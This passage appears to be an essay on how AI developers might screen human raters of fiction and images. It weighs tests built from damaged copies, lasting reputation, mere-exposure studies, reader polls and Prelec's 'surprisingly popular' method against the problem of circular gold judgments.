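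Corradi and colleagues measured how strongly each person's liking depended on complexity, symmetry, curved or angular contours, and balance. These slopes differed greatly between people and were reasonably stable when people were retested. They weren't clearly related to personality, intelligence, or interest in and knowledge of art. A developer could use this method to find raters whose liking doesn't depend on any of the measured features, without deciding in advance whether symmetry is good. It wouldn't exclude the rater who judges by length, because that rater would have the steepest slope for length in the pool.

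### Whether "damaged" is a neutral word

The person who damages a work decides what counts as damage. Suppose a company wants to spoil the two stories from the original example. It could cut the long descriptions from the slower one, but readers who like a fast plot might prefer the shorter version. It could give away the other story's twist in the second paragraph, but readers who don't care about twists might not mind. Each change would test whether the candidate values what the company spoiled.

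Abbott and Trabue's alterations have the same problem. Educated readers in 1921 objected to sentimentality more than many Victorians had, and a reader of free verse may think a broken meter improves a poem. Emily Dickinson's first editors smoothed her rhymes and punctuation when they published her poems in 1890, and later editors restored them. A tester who roughened the 1890 text to make a damaged version might have produced something closer to what Dickinson wrote.

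In wine judging, Pucilowski distinguishes flaws, which can add to a wine's complexity at low concentrations, from faults, which overwhelm it. Vinegar and the yeast *Brettanomyces* can be either, depending on the amount and the taster. Cork taint always counts as a fault once a judge identifies it. Pucilowski also asks judges to accept a well-made wine without defects even if they dislike its style. Judges can separate defects from preferences in this way only where people can agree on what a defect is.

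Some flaws in fiction are like cork taint in wine, in that few readers of any school would want them. For example, a character who died in chapter two might appear alive in chapter five without explanation, or a paragraph might appear twice. Alterations like these are the safest for a test, but they are also the easiest to notice. Subtler alterations test finer perception but depend more on the tester's taste.

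AI researchers deliberately damage works to make training data as well as tests. For *UNION* (2020), Guan and Huang trained a model to tell human-written stories from copies they had spoiled by repeating, replacing, reordering or negating parts of the text. Most of these changes clearly make a story worse, and nobody had to rate the pairs. *Learning to Compose with Professional Photographs on the Web* (Chen, Klopp and colleagues, 2017) treated a professional photograph as better composed than a crop taken from it. That is probably right for most crops, but photographers also crop their own pictures to improve them. A developer can catch some of the alterations that don't make a work worse by having raters check them, as *DramaGrow* did.

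A model trained on such pairs learns to recognize the kinds of damage its makers thought of, but it may learn little about choosing between two undamaged stories, which is most of what developers want from raters.

Asking which version is the original, instead of which is better, makes the test depend less on the tester's taste. The question is factual, and a candidate can answer it correctly while preferring the other version. A reader who likes sentimental verse may still see that the poet who wrote the first stanza would not have written the second. She has to set her own preference aside and think about what the poet was trying to do, which is close to what Hume asked of an unprejudiced critic. The test should use obscure works, because anyone who remembers the poem can answer without judging it. The company can ask separately which version she prefers and not score that answer.

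### Two schools take the same test

In the earlier illustration, candidates from A and B each chose their own school's favorite on 85 percent of pairs. If that holds for every pair, and they have forgotten their first answers, they will repeat a choice with probability

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$$

Suppose the company repeats 20 pairs and requires at least 14 matching answers. About 77 percent of both A's and B's candidates will pass, along with 6 percent of people who toss coins. With 100 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 65, about 99 percent of each school will pass and 0.2 percent of the coin tossers. A longer test made the pool more one-sided when A wrote the gold set, but here it only excludes more of the people who guess.

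Raters who go by length would pass too, so the company needs to add pairs of originals and damaged copies. If it pads half the damaged copies until they are longer than the originals and shortens the other half, a person who always picks the longer text will find the original half the time, no better than guessing. These pairs would also help with a cluster of raters who agree closely for no good reason. If nobody in the cluster can recognize a contradictory plot or a repeated scene, the company can drop the cluster without asking whether the rest of the pool shares its preferences.

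It has no such grounds for dropping either A or B. The candidate who chose the slower story may choose it again a month later, notice the paragraph someone else wrote, and recognize the original ending. Another candidate may pass the same checks and prefer the story with the twist.

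## Checks against lasting reputation, later readers and predicted responses

If both candidates read carefully, the company can't tell which one chose the better story without evidence about the stories themselves. It could look outside its pool of raters, at which works have pleased people for centuries and which stories stay with ordinary readers for months. It could also ask people both what they like and what they expect others to choose.

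### Works that have lasted

Windsor argues that Hume escapes circularity by appealing to long-approved models. A work passes what commentators call the test of time if it wins durable and general approval in different countries and ages. Nobody has to identify a true judge to find out that Homer's work has passed this test. Once some works are known to be good, one can look for good judges by their responses to those works.

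Approval is the wrong response to look for, because works get a lasting reputation by winning nearly everyone's approval. A candidate who praises Homer has therefore shown very little. Likewise, everyone in the story of Sancho's kinsmen thought the wine was good. Windsor thinks a good judge of art stands out, as the kinsmen did, by noticing particular merits and faults that others miss.

Something has to confirm that a supposed fault is real, as the key in the cask did. Windsor relies on general rules for this, which people draw from admired works where a quality is obvious. His example is Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, a great painting in which one disciple's receding hand is too large. A visitor who notices the hand gives some evidence of delicacy, provided her companion accepts proportion as a rule for paintings of this kind. The same hand might not be a fault in a Cubist painting,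 so the rule gives a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Noticing one fault is also weak evidence, so she would have to do this repeatedly to show that she has delicacy.

A company could give candidates an admired but little-read story from the nineteenth century and ask for its weakest passage. It would check each answer against a principle the candidate had already accepted, for example that a narrator should not report what he couldn't know. This takes much longer than twenty clicks, but it avoids the circularity of testing raters against gold judgments that raters supplied. The company still has to assume that lasting approval is a sign of merit, and that the qualities that made old stories last are the ones it wants in new stories.

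### Who keeps a canon

The philosopher James Noxon pointed out that works survive mainly because the people who care most about art protect them, and that connoisseurs earn their standing by appreciating those same works. Windsor accepts this as history but replies that the connoisseurs have no privileged position, because a masterpiece needs general approval, no matter who started that approval.

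Caravaggio's case shows how much a painter's reputation can depend on a few people. He fell out of favor in the mid-seventeenth century, which historians often attribute to attacks by a rival painter, Giovanni Baglione. His reputation recovered only in the early twentieth century, and historians usually credit the critic Roberto Longhi. If a company had built a gold set from the most admired painters of 1850, it would have left Caravaggio out, and a candidate who preferred him to the chosen painters would have lost points. Windsor concedes that Hume never says how many ages and nations are enough.

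Windsor's argument shows that the test of time is logically independent of true judges, since one can describe lasting approval without mentioning them. A company screening raters needs causal independence as well. If the same schooling kept the works in print and taught the candidate to admire them, her answers reflect her schooling rather than her judgment. An early version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a project on judging fiction, observes that MFA programs assign remarkably uniform reading lists and takes this as a sign that people's preferences in writing converge. But uniform reading lists could also produce the convergence, so an MFA graduate who prefers a canonical passage to an obscure one may be repeating what she was taught.

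New kinds of work have no lasting reputation to check raters against. Raters mostly judge text and images that a model produced a few days earlier, and nobody knows which of them people will admire in 2200. Windsor suggests revising Hume's theory to allow several "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own good works and good critics. This would suit dance music or serial fiction on the web better than a single standard based on Homer. However, a young world has few lasting works to test anyone against. Reputation inside one world also can't show whether that world's taste is better than another's, so the revision doesn't help decide between the two schools in the earlier illustration.

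### Liking what one has seen before

Familiarity may also help keep works admired. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, even when they don't remember it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, Cutting (2003) tested whether it helps explain the fame of certain Impressionist paintings.

Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell, assembled 66 pairs of works. The two works in each pair were by the same artist and similar in subject, style and date, and one of them had belonged to the painter and collector Gustave Caillebotte. Over 20 months, Cutting and an assistant searched Cornell's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 works in 980 books. He then showed the pairs to 166 students and asked which work in each pair they liked better.

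The students chose the more often reproduced work 59 percent of the time, although they recognized only 2.7 percent of the images. Their preference was stronger when the gap in reproductions was larger, but it was not reliably related to which works they recognized. Children aged six to nine, who had seen far less art, chose the more often reproduced work 51 percent of the time.

Quality could still explain these results. Publishers may reproduce the better paintings, and children may lack the practice to recognize them. Cutting's last experiment is stronger evidence because he controlled the exposure himself. During 21 lectures, he showed another class the less reproduced work from each of 51 pairs four times and the more reproduced work once, for about two seconds and without comment. When 116 of these students later compared the works in each pair, they chose the more reproduced one 48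 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the same pairs in the first experiment.

The two groups took the course two years apart, but 41 of 50 pairs moved in the same direction, and showing the paintings for a few seconds in a lecture could not have made them better. Cutting accepts that quality could play some part, but he thinks a single process is enough and concludes that exposure alone explains both results. The experiment does not show this, because students who could partly perceive quality might also have ended near 50 percent once the extra exposure shifted their preferences the other way.

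The low recognition rate is a problem for a company that tests candidates on admired works. The company can ask candidates which works they have seen and discard those items, but a candidate may favor a work she doesn't remember seeing. If familiarity raised a candidate's match rate from 0.7 to 0.79, her chance of passing the HPSv3 test would rise from 24 percent to 59 percent without any improvement in her judgment.

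### Seeing bad paintings more often

Cutting's pairs were close matches, so his results could be explained in two ways, which Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) distinguish in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*. People might grow to like whatever they see most, or they might do so only when the works are about equally good. In the second case, exposure would determine which of two similar Monets people prefer, but not whether they prefer Milton to Ogilby.

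Meskin and colleagues repeatedly showed students landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, a very popular American painter whom one reviewer accused of "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". More than 100 students took part, including a control group without this exposure. After seeing Kinkade's paintings more often, students liked them less.

In the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, one of the researchers says that students came to like Millais's paintings more, but Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, say only that liking for them did not decline. The decline in liking for Kinkade's paintings is enough to refute the claim that people grow to like anything they see often.

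The experiment is weaker evidence that quality made the difference. It compared only two painters, who differ in color and sentiment as well as merit. People may tire of very sweet pictures as they tire of very sweet food, and whether that is an artistic fault is debatable. Margaret Moore, another of the researchers, told The Daily Beacon, a student newspaper, that quality was one reason for the result. She also raised the question of how anyone knows that Kinkade's art is bad.

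Meskin and colleagues propose, as a rough test based on their finding, that a work is probably bad if repeated exposure makes people like it less. They considered using Armen Eloyan as another bad painter in follow-up experiments, but dropped him because his paintings grew on them. Dropping him is consistent with their test, but it would spoil an experiment meant to confirm the test. If researchers remove every supposedly bad artist whose work grows on people, exposure is bound to lower liking for the artists who remain. This is the same mistake as filtering data for agreement and then reporting the agreement. A company that used repeated viewing to build a gold set could avoid this mistake by fixing the list of works before anyone looked at them twice.

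According to Big Think, students slightly preferred Kinkade at first. This matters in practice even if the explanation is uncertain, because most raters see a pair only once, so their choices reflect the stage when Kinkade was ahead.

### Prizes and later reputation

A company can't wait two centuries, but it could check whether experts' early verdicts usually predict lasting reputation. Ginsburgh checked this for the Oscars and the Booker Prize in the same 2003 article that covers the piano competition. He concluded that prizes awarded soon after a film or novel appeared poorly predicted which works people still valued decades later.

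The juries had a hard task, because every work on a shortlist has already beaten most of its competitors. With five nominees, a jury that drew lots would pick the eventual favorite one year in five. A jury twice as good would still miss it in 60 percent of years, and its choices would look poor in hindsight. But winning brings publicity and new editions, which should have helped the winners last, so the juries did badly even though judging them by later reputation slightly favors them.

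Gold judgments for close pairs have the same weakness. Twenty artists comparing two good images are roughly like a prize jury with a shortlist of two, except that they usually spend less time deciding. Their judgment may be the best available, but a company has little reason to treat it as a forecast of what people will admire later.

### Votes from readers nobody screened

Readers outside the pool can supply evidence much sooner. The published version of *LitBench* (2026) takes its preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. Nobody tests these readers or asks for their credentials.

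Raw votes are a poor record of preference, so Fein and colleagues selected pairs of stories carefully. Each story had at least 10 upvotes, and the loser had at least 25 percent fewer upvotes than the winner. The winner also had to have been posted later, so it could not have won by being on the site longer. The winner was still the longer story in 65 percent of pairs, so they discarded pairs until length favored neither side. They kept 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

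Their best reward models picked the winner in 78 percent of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, was the best of the general-purpose models they tried, at 73 percent without special training. The selection of training pairs made a large difference. Small reward models trained on much bigger but less carefully selected sets leveled off at 65 and 70 percent, and the one that reached 70 percent mostly preferred the longer story.

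The 78 percent shows that a model can learn the tastes of the forum's readers, but not that other readers share them. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write new stories for 40 of the prompts, then used a reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. When 46 people hired online compared these pairs, they chose the story the reward model had ranked best 56.4 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the top story in a large batch therefore had a lead of only about 0.26 over the bottom one.

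The same reward model did little better on five public collections of writing preferences, most of them about edited or machine-written text. Its accuracy ranged from 47 to 67 percent across the collections and was 52 percent over all 4,736 pairs. Machine-written drafts may be too different from the human stories it learned from. Or the writers who judged many of those drafts may want different things than Reddit's readers do, which would fit the differences other experiments found between expert and lay readers.

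Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs themselves and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, so a candidate who likes slow stories would probably do badly on a qualification test made from *LitBench*. They also acknowledge that votes can reflect the time of posting, social dynamics and an author's existing reputation. Someone can also vote for one story without opening the other, so votes are not direct comparisons like a rater's choices.

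### Asking readers again later

A company could use unscreened readers more directly, to test whether its screening works. Raters who passed the qualification test and a sample of candidates who failed it would choose between the same pairs of new stories. The company would then set aside the pairs on which the two groups' majorities agreed, since those can't show which group judges better.

Next the company would give the disputed stories to ordinary readers who know nothing about either group's choices. Cutting's results are a reason to assign the stories at random and give each the same exposure. After two or three months, the company would ask readers which story they remembered, had recommended to someone, or wanted to read again. It should count readers who gave up halfway as well as those who finished. Otherwise a slow story that drove away most of its readers would be judged only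 by the people who liked it.

If screening is useless, the screened raters' choice should win about half of the disputed pairs. If the true share is 60 percent, the company would need about 200 disputed pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is a small number for a company that collects hundreds of thousands of comparisons, though it would have to keep in touch with the candidates it rejected.

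This check removes two kinds of circularity, because the company no longer treats the chosen raters' preferences or their agreement as proof of quality. But it still has to decide whose later responses count, and whether wanting to reread a work matters more than recommending it. Readers may have got exactly what they wanted from a thriller they finished in one night and forgot.

The poll also measures popularity, which is not quite what Hume had in mind. He meant approval that had lasted through changes in fashion and spread across countries. A few months with readers from one country can remove the effect of first impressions, but not the effect of the period those readers live in. A poll also counts readers who skimmed equally with readers who noticed everything, whereas Hume cared about the judgment of the attentive readers.

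A poll also doesn't measure how strongly readers prefer a story. If 60 readers slightly prefer the story with the twist and 40 love the slower one, the story with the twist wins. A publisher might still earn more from the slower story, and true judges might think it better, even though the poll accurately measured how many people preferred each.

### Answers more popular than people expect

Polls can also give the wrong answer to a factual question. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy propose a method for recovering a right answer that only a minority knows. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

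Suppose 100 readers see two versions of a stanza by Emily Dickinson, her rough original and an editor's smoothed one, and have to say which she wrote.

1. Sixty readers choose the smooth version and 40 choose the rough one.
2. Those who chose the smooth version predict, on average, that 78 percent of readers will choose it. Those who chose the rough version can see that the smooth one is tempting, and predict that 66 percent will choose it.
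3. The average prediction for the smooth version is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66, or 73.2 percent, which leaves 26.8 percent for the rough one.
4. The smooth version got 60 percent, less than predicted, and the rough one got 40 percent, more than predicted. The method selects the rough version, although a majority vote would have selected the other.

To see why this can work, let $a$ be the share of readers who would choose the rough version if Dickinson wrote it, and $b$ the share who would choose it if she did not. Readers don't know which is the case. One who thinks there is a probability $q$ that the rough version is hers should predict that its share will be

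$$qa + (1-q)b$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, and nobody is certain which version is hers, every prediction of the rough version's share lies between the two. Its actual share is therefore higher than everyone predicted if it is hers ($a$), and lower if it is not ($b$). In the example, $a$ is 40 percent and $b$ is 10 percent. Readers who chose the smooth version put the chance that the rough one is hers at 40 percent, so they predict a share of 22 percent for it. Readers who chose the rough version put the chance at 80 percent and predict 34 percent.

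The predictions can distinguish a pool that is mostly right from one that is wrong just as often, which agreement data alone can't do, so a gold judgment no longer has to depend on the majority being right. The method assumes that an answer attracts more people when it is true than when it is false, and that people have a fair idea of how others would respond in each case. If the 40 readers who chose the rough version had predicted that 70 percent would agree with them, the average prediction for it would have been 41.2 percent, and the method would have selected the smooth version.

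Prelec and colleagues tried the method on art prices. Art professionals and MIT students without training in art judged the price ranges of 90 twentieth-century works from reproductions. Both groups tended to underestimate the prices of expensive works, and the method corrected some of the majority's mistakes. Across all 490 questions in the article, which also covered state capitals, general knowledge and skin lesions, it made about 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting.

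The researchers could count errors because they could look up the prices. Prices reflect what buyers will pay, which depends on fame and scarcity as well as merit. The experiment shows that the method can find knowledge about art that most of a group lacks, but it does not show whether the expensive works were better.

If the question is simply which story people prefer, there is no right answer for the method to find, and its result can change even when nobody's preference does. Suppose 60 readers prefer the twist and 40 prefer the slower story, and the second group predicts that half of all readers will prefer the twist. If the first group predicts 70 percent, the average prediction is 62 percent and the slower story is surprisingly popular. If the first group predicts 65 percent, the average is 59 percent and the twist is surprisingly popular.

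### Knowing a preference without sharing it

Predictions are more useful here for testing candidates. Suppose 66 percent of an unscreened group of readers chose the story with the twist over the slower one. One candidate prefers the slower story but predicts that 70 percent of readers will choose the twist. A second candidate prefers the twist and predicts that 95 percent will agree. A qualification test that counts matches with the majority would mark the first candidate wrong and the second right, though the first candidate's prediction was much closer.

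The company could score each candidate's prediction and leave her preference unscored. It would then learn whether a candidate who disagrees with most readers knows that she does, and a candidate from school B would have no reason to imitate school A. Candidates should predict the choices of an unscreened group. If they predicted the choices of the company's existing raters, 94 percent of whom are from A, the company would be testing how well candidates know A's taste. It should also use many readers for each pair, since with 100 readers the true share could easily be nine points higher or lower than the measured one.

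Asking candidates to predict readers' preferences removes the assumption that a candidate who prefers the less popular story has made a mistake. The company still has to decide whether knowing an audience is a qualification for the job. It plainly is for someone who will choose between drafts of an advertisement. It is less clear for a judge of fiction. An experienced marketing manager might get the best score, because a candidate can predict readers well by knowing that they like twists and long stories, without noticing much about either story in front of her.
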